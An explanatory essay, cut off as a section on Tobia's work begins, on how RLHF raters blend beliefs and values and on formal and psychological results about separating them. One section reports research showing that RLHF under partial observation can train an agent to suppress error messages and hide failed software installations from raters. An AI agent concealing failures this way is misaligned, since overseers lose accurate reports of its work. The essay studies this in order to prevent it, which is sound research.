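# Raters blending what is likely with what is desirable in human feedback

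## What a rater's answer is supposed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A company shows a person two replies to the same request and asks which is better. It collects many thousands of these choices, fits a second model to predict them, and trains the first model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks where a good answer is hard to define in code but fairly easy to recognise. The people who judge are called raters (many papers write "annotators" or "labellers"), and each recorded choice between two outputs is a preference label.

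A rater may call a reply better because it is probably true, because most people would pick it, because she likes it, or because it is what a machine ought to say. An answer that combines two or more of these judgments in unknown proportions is a blend. Whether a blend does harm depends on what the company wanted to learn from the rater, which companies have rarely specified.

### From a choice to a reward

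Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds. They marked one clip as better, declared a tie, or said they could not compare the two, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score the clips so that the ones people preferred tended to score higher. The agent meanwhile learned to maximize this predicted reward.

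In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to increase the reward the language model's replies received, with a penalty for replies that differed too much from those it would have given before this step.

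To turn choices into numbers, both teams used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For replies A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training infers the lead from raters' choices. If a share p of raters picks A, the best-fitting lead is ln(p/(1−p)). Only differences between rewards matter, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The formula is still in ordinary use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses it to fit a separate reward model to each user's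 choices.

The formula assumes a single hidden quantity behind each choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, describes it as a latent strength that observed preferences reflect with some noise. Every choice therefore counts as a report of value. Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for error, a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. This doesn't cover a rater who understands the question differently, because her answers lean the same way every time. Collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of that bias but doesn't remove it.

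Suppose 60 of 100 raters take "better" to mean "more likely true" and pick A, while the other 40 take it to mean "nicer to read" and pick B. The formula gives A a lead of ln(60/40), about 0.41. It would give the same lead if all 100 had judged the same quality and split 60 to 40 in favour of A.

### Four judgments about one pair of replies

Suppose a user writes that his lower back has hurt for two weeks and asks whether he needs a scan. Reply A is two sentences long and says he probably doesn't, because most pain of this kind settles within weeks and a scan seldom changes the treatment. Reply B is longer and kinder. It suggests that a scan would be a sensible way to find the cause and lists the signs that call for urgent care, such as numbness around the groin, weakness in the legs or loss of bladder control.

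When asked which reply is more likely correct, one rater picks A because she has read that early scans rarely help. This answer reports her factual expectation, which is what she believes is true, usual or going to happen. When asked which reply most users would pick, she says B because she thinks people like a reply that makes an effort for them and offers something to do. This answer reports a predicted opinion, which is her belief about what other people (or the company) would answer.

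Her own preference, meaning the reply she likes better, is A, because she likes short answers. But when asked which reply the system should give, she goes back to B. She thinks a system that advises many strangers should not leave out the warning signs, even if some people get a needless scan. This is a normative judgment, about what ought to be done or what breaks a rule, and it can conflict with her own preference, as it does here.

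Her answers are consistent, but a form with the single question "which is better?" will record A or B depending on which of the four questions she takes it to mean. A label of A could come from her belief about scans or her preference for brevity, and a label of B could be a forecast about users or a judgment about machines. We can't tell which from the label, because a formal proof shows that choices alone do not determine both the beliefs and the values behind them. A form can, however, put the four questions separately.

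### What raters are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play and argues that designers have to decide which role theirs play before they can tell whether they are collecting the right judgments.

In the first, extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they dislike. In the second, evidence, the raters' judgments give the designers reason to believe something they did not already know, either a plain fact or a fact about what some community believes or likes. In the third, authority, the raters decide what the system will do, and the designers are obliged to comply even where they disagree. A single contractor does not have that authority, but Coyne thinks a group could gain it by being a random or representative sample of the public,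 provided the designers have agreed to defer to it. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

Coyne does not use the four judgments, but they line up with the roles fairly well. Applied to the back-pain replies, the scheme looks like this:

| Role | A suitable question | Judgment it calls for | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply best fits company policy? | Predicted opinion (the company's) | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own answers; agreement between raters | One answer per pair; disagreement is noise |
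| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, which reply is more likely correct? | Factual expectation | People who know the subject | Agreement between raters | The majority answer usually suffices |
| Evidence about community opinion | Which would most users pick? Or, to a representative sample: which do you prefer? | Predicted opinion, or own preference | Good judges of the community, or a cross-section of it | Neither of the above | The share choosing each reply |
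| Authority | Which reply should the system give? | Normative judgment | A random, representative sample | Neither of the above | Open; majority rule is a starting point |

The last two columns matter because the same split among raters means different things depending on the question. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A. If they were asked which reply is correct, and they judge independently and are right more often than wrong, the majority is a better guide than any one rater. The designers can then record A and disregard the other 30 answers, though low agreement would be a warning sign. If the raters were asked which reply users like, the 30 answers are part of the finding, and low agreement is a fact about the public. The Bradley-Terry formula does not represent this difference and gives A a lead of about 0.85 in both cases.

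Some roles cannot be combined. Designers who recruit raters for agreeing with them cannot also claim to be bound by the raters' independent verdict. Coyne argues that extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves want labels to track the truth or the community's view. Evidence and authority can be compatible, as with a jury, whose verdict people have reason to respect both because juries tend to get things right and because of how their members were chosen.

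Coyne advises splitting the rating task by subject and giving each part its own role. Ratings of tone can serve as extension, ratings of medication dosage as evidence about facts, ratings of offensiveness as evidence about community standards, and ratings on politically disputed questions as authority. The back-pain pair would split into at least two parts, since whether scans help is a question of fact and how warmly to write is a question of house style. Somebody must still decide how much each part counts when they conflict. Coyne answers that a single overall score already contains a hidden weighting, and that designers can assign the weighting itself to one of the three roles. That seems right, but choosing which role should set the weights is as hard as choosing the weights.

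Whether blending is an error therefore depends on the purpose. A company that only wants to forecast which reply its users will choose can leave the four judgments mixed together, as long as future users mix them in the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested roughly this use at Anthropic. The reward model trained only on choices about helpfulness gave very well calibrated probabilities of which reply a rater would pick.

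The same scores are not a reliable measure of accuracy. The raters had been told that "lying isn't helpful", but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check facts much, and the raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The reward model also made a few confident errors on a separate test. In the worst, it scored a fluent account of American elections that gave the wrong numbers of electors far above a plain admission of ignorance. This error is weaker evidence about raters than the broken links are. Anthropic's researchers had written the bad reply by hand, and the reward model had trained only on text from models, so unfamiliar material may explain the failure.

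### Instructions that leave the purpose open

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen", and explained what "better" meant for each task. For one simulated robot, the first criterion was movement of its centre to the right, and height broke ties. Contractors were to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. This is extension with almost no guesswork, so the assumption that a choice reflects value is close to true here, though the value is the designers'.

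Researchers working on language models kept the formula but lost much of that precision. Bai and colleagues asked for the "more helpful and honest" reply and deliberately let raters interpret the terms as they saw fit. Coyne counts this as evidence, given the researchers' appeal to the wisdom of the crowd. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the raters agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues called this poor. Raters interpreting the question differently, carelessness, or honest differences in taste could each produce such a figure.

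Coyne calls it fragmentation when unclear instructions leave some raters imitating the designers, others applying an outside standard and others in effect voting. He suggests that fragmentation may partly explain the low agreement between raters that is common in this field. This is a reasonable guess, but he doesn't measure fragmentation, and he calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters. A comparison with InstructGPT doesn't settle the point either. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but OpenAI had screened them partly for agreement with its researchers, which alone could raise the figure.

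OpenAI's published instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT call for several of the four judgments at once. Raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and for most tasks to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. Of the back-pain replies, A is more truthful about scans, and B does more to prevent harm. When replies are about equally helpful but fail in different ways, the rater should ask which is more likely to harm the end user. This requires a forecast and probably favours B. In borderline cases, the guiding principle is which output she would rather receive from an assistant trying to help her. This is her own preference, and it favours A. Coyne complains that a rater following these instructions cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own sense of harm or the community's.

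OpenAI's labels for training and for evaluation also measured different things. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but prioritized truth and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a particular group's preferences, which the instructions and the setting of a paid job had influenced, and through the instructions to the researchers' preferences as well. They had also tried asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether a reply denigrates a protected class.

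A ranking can combine likelihood and desirability without confusing them, as a second InstructGPT sheet shows. Raters scored continuations of sentences, some of them offensive, for toxicity and, separately, for plausibility, meaning how little it would surprise them to find the continuation on the internet. They then ranked the continuations from best to worst, under a rule that toxicity should decide whenever all of them were plausible. OpenAI chose to mix a factual expectation with a normative judgment in the final ranking, and the separate scores make it possible to check how raters did so.

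### Human ratings in 2026

People still rate outputs for the leading companies, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the training depends on their ratings. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that the later stages of training aim for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic publishes. In Coyne's terms, that aim leans towards extension, but the card does not describe what the workers are told to look for.

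OpenAI's disclosures are less specific about ratings. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users and from "human trainers and researchers" among the training data. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from earlier models, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention preference ratings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning" but not who or what does the grading.

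Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because of its cost. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, the correct answer can replace the preferred one. Elsewhere, a preference label records only which reply the rater preferred, and all the replies may have been wrong. Some labels now come from ordinary users, who see two replies in a chat window and click on one, generally without instructions.

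Researchers who use an AI judge still have to choose which question it should answer. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the prompts for its judge model, which are more explicit than most instructions to people. In one, the judge decides whether a response is harmful. In another, it clearly has to predict other people's opinions, choosing which of two answers to a question on the discussion site Reddit readers are more likely to upvote, although the space for its reply is labeled "Preferred Answer".

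## Formal results on separating beliefs from values

In expected utility theory, decision theorists' standard account of choice under uncertainty, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Her choice depends on the products, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell how much of it came from the probabilities and how much from the values.

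Suppose a user asks whether he can take two medicines together. One reply answers directly, and the other sends him to a pharmacist. Score the pharmacist reply at 0 and a direct answer that does no harm at 1. The first rater puts the risk of harm from the direct reply at 20% and thinks the harm would be 5 times as bad as the benefit is good. Her total for the direct reply is

$$0.80 \times 1 - 0.20 \times 5 = 0.80 - 1.00 = -0.20$$

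The second rater puts the risk at only 5% but weighs harm at 20 times the benefit. Her total is 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, so she rejects the direct reply, as the first rater does.

If the true risk is 5%, the direct reply is better by the first rater's values, since it now scores 0.95 − 0.25 = +0.70. Nothing changes for the second rater. A company with good data on drug interactions should overturn the first label and keep the second, but it can't tell which is which from the labels alone because they are identical.

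Repeating the question enough times would reveal a rater's total, but not the combination of beliefs and values that produced it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with a total of −0.20 picks the direct reply about 45% of the time, and a rater with a total of −0.05 picks it about 49% of the time. But a rater who put the risk at 5% and weighed harm at 23 times the benefit would also arrive at −0.20.

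### What Savage's theorem assumes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how a person's choices could reveal both her probabilities and her values, given enough choices of the right kind. In his framework the world is in one of several states, she doesn't know which, and each act has a consequence for her in each state. If her choices between acts obey a list of axioms, she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a set of probabilities and a utility function. Her choices determine the probabilities uniquely, and they determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit.

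The method is to hold a prize fixed and move it between states. For example, a rater chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the medicines interact and one that pays $100 if they don't. If she takes the second bet, she thinks an interaction is less likely than no interaction, whatever $100 is worth to her. This inference depends largely on two of the axioms, which require that she rank consequences the same way in every state and that the size of the prize not affect which event she bets on. A preference label is much poorer evidence of her beliefs, because two replies usually differ in both their risks and their rewards.

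The inference also needs $100 to be worth the same to her in both states. Economists call utility state-dependent when it varies with the state, and Savage's axioms do not exclude all forms of it, as Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows with a short proof. Start with probabilities p and a utility function u that fit a person's choices. Pick any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Then for every consequence x,

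$$p(s)\,u(x) = q(s) \cdot \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

If the probabilities change and the utilities in each state are rescaled to compensate, every act keeps its expected utility, so the person's choices stay the same and still obey the axioms. In Baccelli's example, a person doesn't care whether she bets on an event or against it. The usual conclusion, that she gives the event a probability of 1/2, assumes that prizes are worth the same to her whether or not it happens. A probability of 1/3 fits just as well if prizes are worth twice as much to her when the event happens.

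The first rater has a double of this sort, who believes the risk is 5% but whose utilities are 4 times as large if harm occurs and about 16% smaller if it doesn't. The two would agree on every possible choice. State-dependence is natural in ratings, too. A curt reply matters little to a healthy user but may matter a great deal to someone who is ill and frightened.

Many decision theorists hold that choices can reveal a person's beliefs only when the person has some influence over which state comes about. Baccelli disputes this, and argues that the problem is less severe under some alternatives to expected utility theory. Another solution is to ask people what they believe. Economists who want to infer everything from choices exclude verbal reports, but a company that employs raters has no reason to exclude them. If the first rater reports a 20% risk, her rejection implies that she weighs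 the harm at more than 4 times the benefit. If the second reports 5%, her rejection implies more than 19 times. These figures are lower bounds, and their accuracy depends on the reported probabilities.

### When the rater may also choose badly

Savage assumes a consistent person, but real raters misread, get tired and follow habits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about a person who might be irrational in any way. They split the person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases, mistakes and false beliefs. The observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation and has to infer both parts from that.

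An observer can't determine what a rater wants from her behaviour alone, because any reward function can be paired with a planner, a rule for turning rewards into choices, that produces the same behaviour. One such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. If a rater always picks the longer reply, she may like long replies and choose well, want nothing in particular and click out of habit, or hate long replies and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

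Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the perverse rater. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together. Given a program for a rater who wants something and chooses sensibly, reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more instructions, so the perverse version is almost as simple. The program for a rater who wants nothing is close to the shortest possible. They also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much longer than this, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

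People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions. The Bradley-Terry formula makes one such assumption, that raters pick the better option more often than not and that their errors are random. This rules out the perverse rater, but it also rules out an ordinary rater whose false belief about drug interactions pushes all her labels in the same direction.

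### Three ways to score a clip

Researchers working on robots and games have looked for plausible assumptions that are still strong enough to separate goals from beliefs. In this work, a rater compares two partial trajectories, which are short records of states and actions that end before the game does. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three formulas for the score a rater gives a partial trajectory. Under each formula, the difference between two scores determines how often the rater picks one trajectory over the other.

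Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the state and action at step $t$, let $r$ be the reward, and let $s_T$ be the clip's final state.

| Model | Score of the clip | Where the rater's beliefs enter |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ | Nowhere |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)\right]$ | In every step |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | In the last term |

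Christiano and colleagues used partial return, which adds up the rewards inside the clip and ignores what comes after. Knox and colleagues proposed cumulative advantage, which adds up $Q_* - V_*$ for each action in the clip. $Q_*$ is the total reward to expect after taking that action and playing perfectly from then on, and $V_*$ is the total to expect from perfect play in that state. The best action scores zero and all others are negative. Bootstrapped return adds up the rewards inside the clip and then adds $V$, the rater's own estimate of the reward that will follow, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

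Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid, where each step carries a penalty of 1. The robot takes one step in clip A, to the left edge, and two steps in clip B. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

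Partial return gives −1 for A and −2 for B, so it favours A whatever the rater believes. Cumulative advantage can account for either choice, but it leads to a bad inference when the rater is mistaken. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, the rater thinks it does, and she picks A. A learner that uses the real grid and models her as knowing it can fit her choice only by putting a large reward on the left, which records her false belief as a goal.

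Bootstrapped return avoids this. In an invented example, the rater who believes in wrapping values the left edge at 9 and the end of clip B at 7, so clip A scores −1 + 9 = 8 and clip B scores −2 + 7 = 5. The other rater values the left edge at only 3, so A scores 2 and B still scores 5. The raters choose differently even though they have the same reward function, which gives −1 per step.

The learner never sees V, so it has to use other comparisons to tell whether a rater likes the left edge for itself or for where she thinks it leads. This is possible because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. A rater who likes the edge for itself will give credit to clips that pass through it and end somewhere else, but one who likes it only for where it leads won't. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and any preference between them reflects reward alone.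 Similarly, a chess rater may often choose clips in which the opponent loses the queen, although all she wants is to win.

A learner that leaves out V, the value the rater assigns to the state where a clip ends, can misjudge which action is better even when the rater's beliefs are correct. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 0.5. The clip with the worse action ends in a state the rater values at +1, and the clip with the better action ends in one she values at −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so she tends to choose the clip with the worse action. If this pair comes up often enough, the learner ranks the worse action above the better one. Its estimate of her goals therefore depends on which pairs the company showed her.

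The next table shows whether unlimited data would recover the rater's goals, according to Marklund and Van Roy. In the two rows on cumulative advantage, the learner knows how the environment really works.

| How the rater chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
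| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but the third row shows a serious gap. If raters judge each move by how good they think it was and misunderstand the environment, none of the three models recovers what they want. Which rule people follow is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues found that their learned rewards reflected events that raters anticipated, which is evidence against pure partial return but doesn't decide between the other two.

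### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs if two axioms hold. Axiom 1 concerns what the rater ultimately wants when she compares gambles whose outcomes are endless futures. It requires a reward function such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected long-run reward is higher.

Axiom 2 connects these ultimate preferences to her choices between clips. The rater has beliefs about how the robot will act and how the world will respond after a clip ends. She prefers one clip to another exactly when, under those beliefs, she would prefer the gamble that begins with the first clip to the gamble that begins with the second. Her beliefs can be false, but she must apply the same ones to every clip, and they must imply that the starting point does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

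The theorem has two parts. First, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips. Second, in any such pair, r alone ranks the endless futures as she does. This is surprising because her beliefs about the future, which may be false, affected every choice.

The proof subtracts $\bar{r}$, the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run, from the reward at every step. Her score for a clip is then the sum of $r - \bar{r}$ over its steps, plus $V$, the surplus over the average that she expects from the final state onwards. Her beliefs about the future affect the sum only through $\bar{r}$, which is the same at every step, so subtracting it doesn't change how she ranks endless futures. The rest of her beliefs affect only $V$, which the learner can discard.

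This is why the axiom needs the condition about starting points. If the rater thinks that one bad step could trap the robot forever, the average depends on where the clip ended, and the proof fails. The restriction is awkward for safety work, where the mistakes that matter most are often irreversible.

In its general form, the theorem also requires the rater's preference between every pair of clips, of every length. Raters may make random errors as long as they choose the clip they prefer more than half the time, but then they must compare each pair many times. Assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula reduces the data needed and makes short clips sufficient. Marklund and Van Roy tried this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the opposite side. The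 learner recovered the shared goal from either rater's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

The 600 comparisons per square came from simulated raters who followed the assumed formula exactly. Learning slowed when Marklund and Van Roy gave more weight to the raters' expectations about the future, and sped up when all clips ended in the same square. They did not test people, though other researchers have run a human study of a related belief-based preference model.

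### Raters who see or notice only part

Marklund and Van Roy assume that the rater sees everything in the clip. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, its installation may have failed silently or the agent may never have tried to install it. If the rater thinks suppression is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible error message. Ordinary RLHF then trains the agent to hide its failures.

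Lang and colleagues describe the rater's beliefs by a matrix B. The entry B(s | o) is the probability she gives to the full sequence of events s after observing o. If G(s) is the total reward of that sequence, she scores what she saw by the average

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Ordinary RLHF treats this average as the reward for what actually happened. A learner given B can do better, and Lang and colleagues prove how much of G it can recover. They show that unlimited comparisons determine G except for an added constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity, written as $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. A change belongs to this set if it could arise from adding up rewards for individual states and if it averages to zero, under her beliefs, for every observation. If the set contains only zero, modelling her beliefs makes G identifiable up to the constant.

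In the example with hidden errors, knowing the rater's beliefs is not enough to recover her values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely and gives the log a score of 6. She may value both cases at 6, or the open installation at 10 and the one with suppressed messages at 2, or the open one at 2 and the suppressed one at 10. Her labels would be the same in all three situations. A learner that settles on the last will reward suppression, even with a perfect model of her beliefs. In a second example, the agent can produce long logs that the rater dislikes reading. This example has no ambiguity, because rewards have to add up across states, which ties the hidden cases to ones that she can tell apart.

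Lang and colleagues ran four simulations based on these examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a learner that knew B found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, since their theory left some ambiguity in that case. They also prove that when the ambiguity is zero, sufficiently small errors in B cause only proportionately small errors in G. This matters because no company will ever know B exactly. B has a column for every possible sequence of events, and nobody holds beliefs in that much detail.

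In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace sequences with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid. A rater has a fixed value for each feature and scores an output by the features she believes it has. If the learner knows what she believes about each output, it can recover her values by solving linear equations. In one invented example, a child, Alice, scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 imply values of −2, 2, 1 and −1 for the four features.

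This works if the features of every possible output are a weighted combination of those the rater believed were present in the outputs she scored. Lang and Forré call a model with this property complete. In their example, a rater scores code samples and never notices a security vulnerability in any of them, so her scores contain no information about whether she likes or dislikes vulnerabilities. Adding one sample in which she notices a vulnerability fixes the problem, even if she still misses the one in another sample.

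Correcting for a rater's oversight depends on knowing which vulnerability she missed. Suppose she gives valid code 2 points and subtracts 3 for a vulnerability. Two valid samples each contain one, but she notices only the first, so her scores are −1 and 2. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that she noticed both treats the samples as equivalent and averages their scores to 0.5. It estimates the penalty as 1.5, half the real one, because it counts her oversight as tolerance of the vulnerability.

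Lang and Forré prove that a substitute for the true model of a rater's beliefs is enough, provided that it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. To avoid writing down the beliefs by hand, they propose using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A learner would fit a simple scoring rule to a version of the model whose representations capture only as much about an output as the rater understands, then apply the same rule to the full version. One could get the weaker version by withholding what the rater didn't see, telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier stage of its training. Lang and Forré call this matching of beliefs the most speculative part of the plan and report no experiments on it.

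### From trajectories to ratings of text

The alignment theorem does not apply well to a rater comparing two chat replies. Marklund and Van Roy point out that their method relies on clips that show outcomes as well as actions, so that a rater can judge to some extent whether the robot is meeting her goals. A reply about back pain does not show whether the user later recovers or gets a needless scan. In the bootstrapped formula, most of what the rater cares about is therefore in V, her forecast, and very little is in r.

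Ordinary preference data also lacks the comparisons needed to separate the reward r from the value function V, because it compares whole replies to the same prompt. If the state is the text so far, two different replies never end in the same state, so V never cancels out. A learner could set r to zero everywhere, let V equal the score of each finished reply, and fit the labels perfectly. Ruling this out would require comparisons between fragments that start and stop at different points.

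Agents that write software or operate a computer are closer to the robots, because their work has steps and visible results. Two runs can end with identical files, and a rater who still prefers one presumably cares about how the agent got there. The results on partial observation apply to agents almost directly, since hardly anyone reads all of a long log.

The feature model is the most promising for single replies because it doesn't need steps. It does require knowing what each rater believed about each reply. A company could ask raters how likely each reply is to be correct, or to cause harm, but the inferred values would then depend on how good their answers are. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of their theory to future work, so there is no guarantee yet about how much moderately wrong reports would distort those values. Someone also has to choose the features. If raters favour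 familiar wording and the model has no feature for it, the effect will be wrongly included in the value of another feature, which is one reason to give typicality its own term in a reward.

All of these models separate a choice into beliefs about the output or its consequences and a single set of values. They don't distinguish a rater's own preferences from her prediction of other people's preferences, or what she likes from what she thinks is right. If she picks the reply she thinks the company wants, the values in the formula are the company's wishes as she imagines them, and a learner could recover those exactly without learning anything about her own values.

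## Psychological experiments on what people call normal, reasonable or probable

The formal models treat a rater's beliefs and values as separate until she combines them in a choice. Psychologists have found that the two can mix earlier, when a person judges what is normal or what will happen. How much they mix depends heavily on what the person is asked.

### Average, ideal and normal amounts

In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe recruited 92 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them about 20 everyday quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. They split participants at random into three groups of about 30. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the third gave "a normal amount". Each person answered only one version, so participants could not adjust one answer to fit another.

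The mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average amount, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal. The table gives some of the other results. Its last column comes from a second study, in which 101 new participants rated particular amounts from very small to very large. Bear and Knobe used these ratings to estimate the amount people consider neither small nor large.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal | Neither small nor large |
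|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television per day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Lies told per week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 23.0 |
| Servings of vegetables per month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 | 35.5 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 32.5 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 17.8 |
| Books read per year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities (70%), compared with a third expected by chance. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

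They then tested whether the ideal helps to predict the normal amount once the average is known. Let N, A and I be the mean normal, average and ideal answers for a quantity. The two models were

$$\ln N = a + b \ln A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln N = a + b \ln A + c \ln I$$

The first explained 93% of the variation between quantities and the second 96%. Both figures are high partly because the quantities differ so much in size, from a few computer crashes to 2,000 calories. To decide whether the better fit justified the extra term, Bear and Knobe used the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each term added. The scores were 29.18 without the ideal and 17.99 with it, which gives an evidence ratio of

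$$e^{(29.18-17.99)/2} \approx 269$$

in favour of including it. For the ratings of small and large, the ratio was only about 4 and the ideal had very little weight. Bear and Knobe suggest that this may be because the amounts they asked about were always centred on the average.

A weighted mean would be the simplest way to combine the two, but it always lies between its components, and six of the normal amounts did not. Three of the six fell outside again when Bear and Knobe repeated the study with more people. The other three may have been noise, since some of the original misses were as small as the one for books. Bear and Knobe conclude that something else also affects what people call normal, perhaps the median or another statistic.

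In a third study, 542 participants rated short descriptions of things such as teachers, dogs and salads. Some judged how average or how ideal each one was, and others judged whether it was a "good", "paradigmatic" or "prototypical" example of its kind. Bear and Knobe pooled the last three wordings and found that averageness and idealness both raised the score, but scores also differed between the wordings. On a scale of 1 to 7, a young teacher who inspires all her students scored 3.00 for averageness and 6.56 for idealness. She scored 6.67 as a "good example" of a high-school teacher, 5.00 as a "paradigmatic" one and 3.09 as a "prototypical" one. Each of the last three figures comes from only about ten people, but the gap between "good" and "prototypical" is large enough to suggest that changing one word in a question can change how much the answer depends on values.

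The fourth study tested cause and effect with an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade from A to F for how good each was for hunting. Bear and Knobe varied both the average length and the length that earned the best grade. Some of the 302 participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and the rest to show an average one.

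Both the average length and the best length influenced the stagnar length that participants showed as normal. The best length did not move their "average" stagnar closer to it, and if anything moved it slightly further away. People can therefore report what is usual without mixing in what is good if they are asked to, which is encouraging for anyone who designs rating forms.

### Reasonable amounts

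A rating guideline might ask for a reasonable amount of detail or caution. Courts also use the word "reasonable", and legal scholars disagree about whether it refers to what people usually do or what they should do. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested how ordinary people use it.

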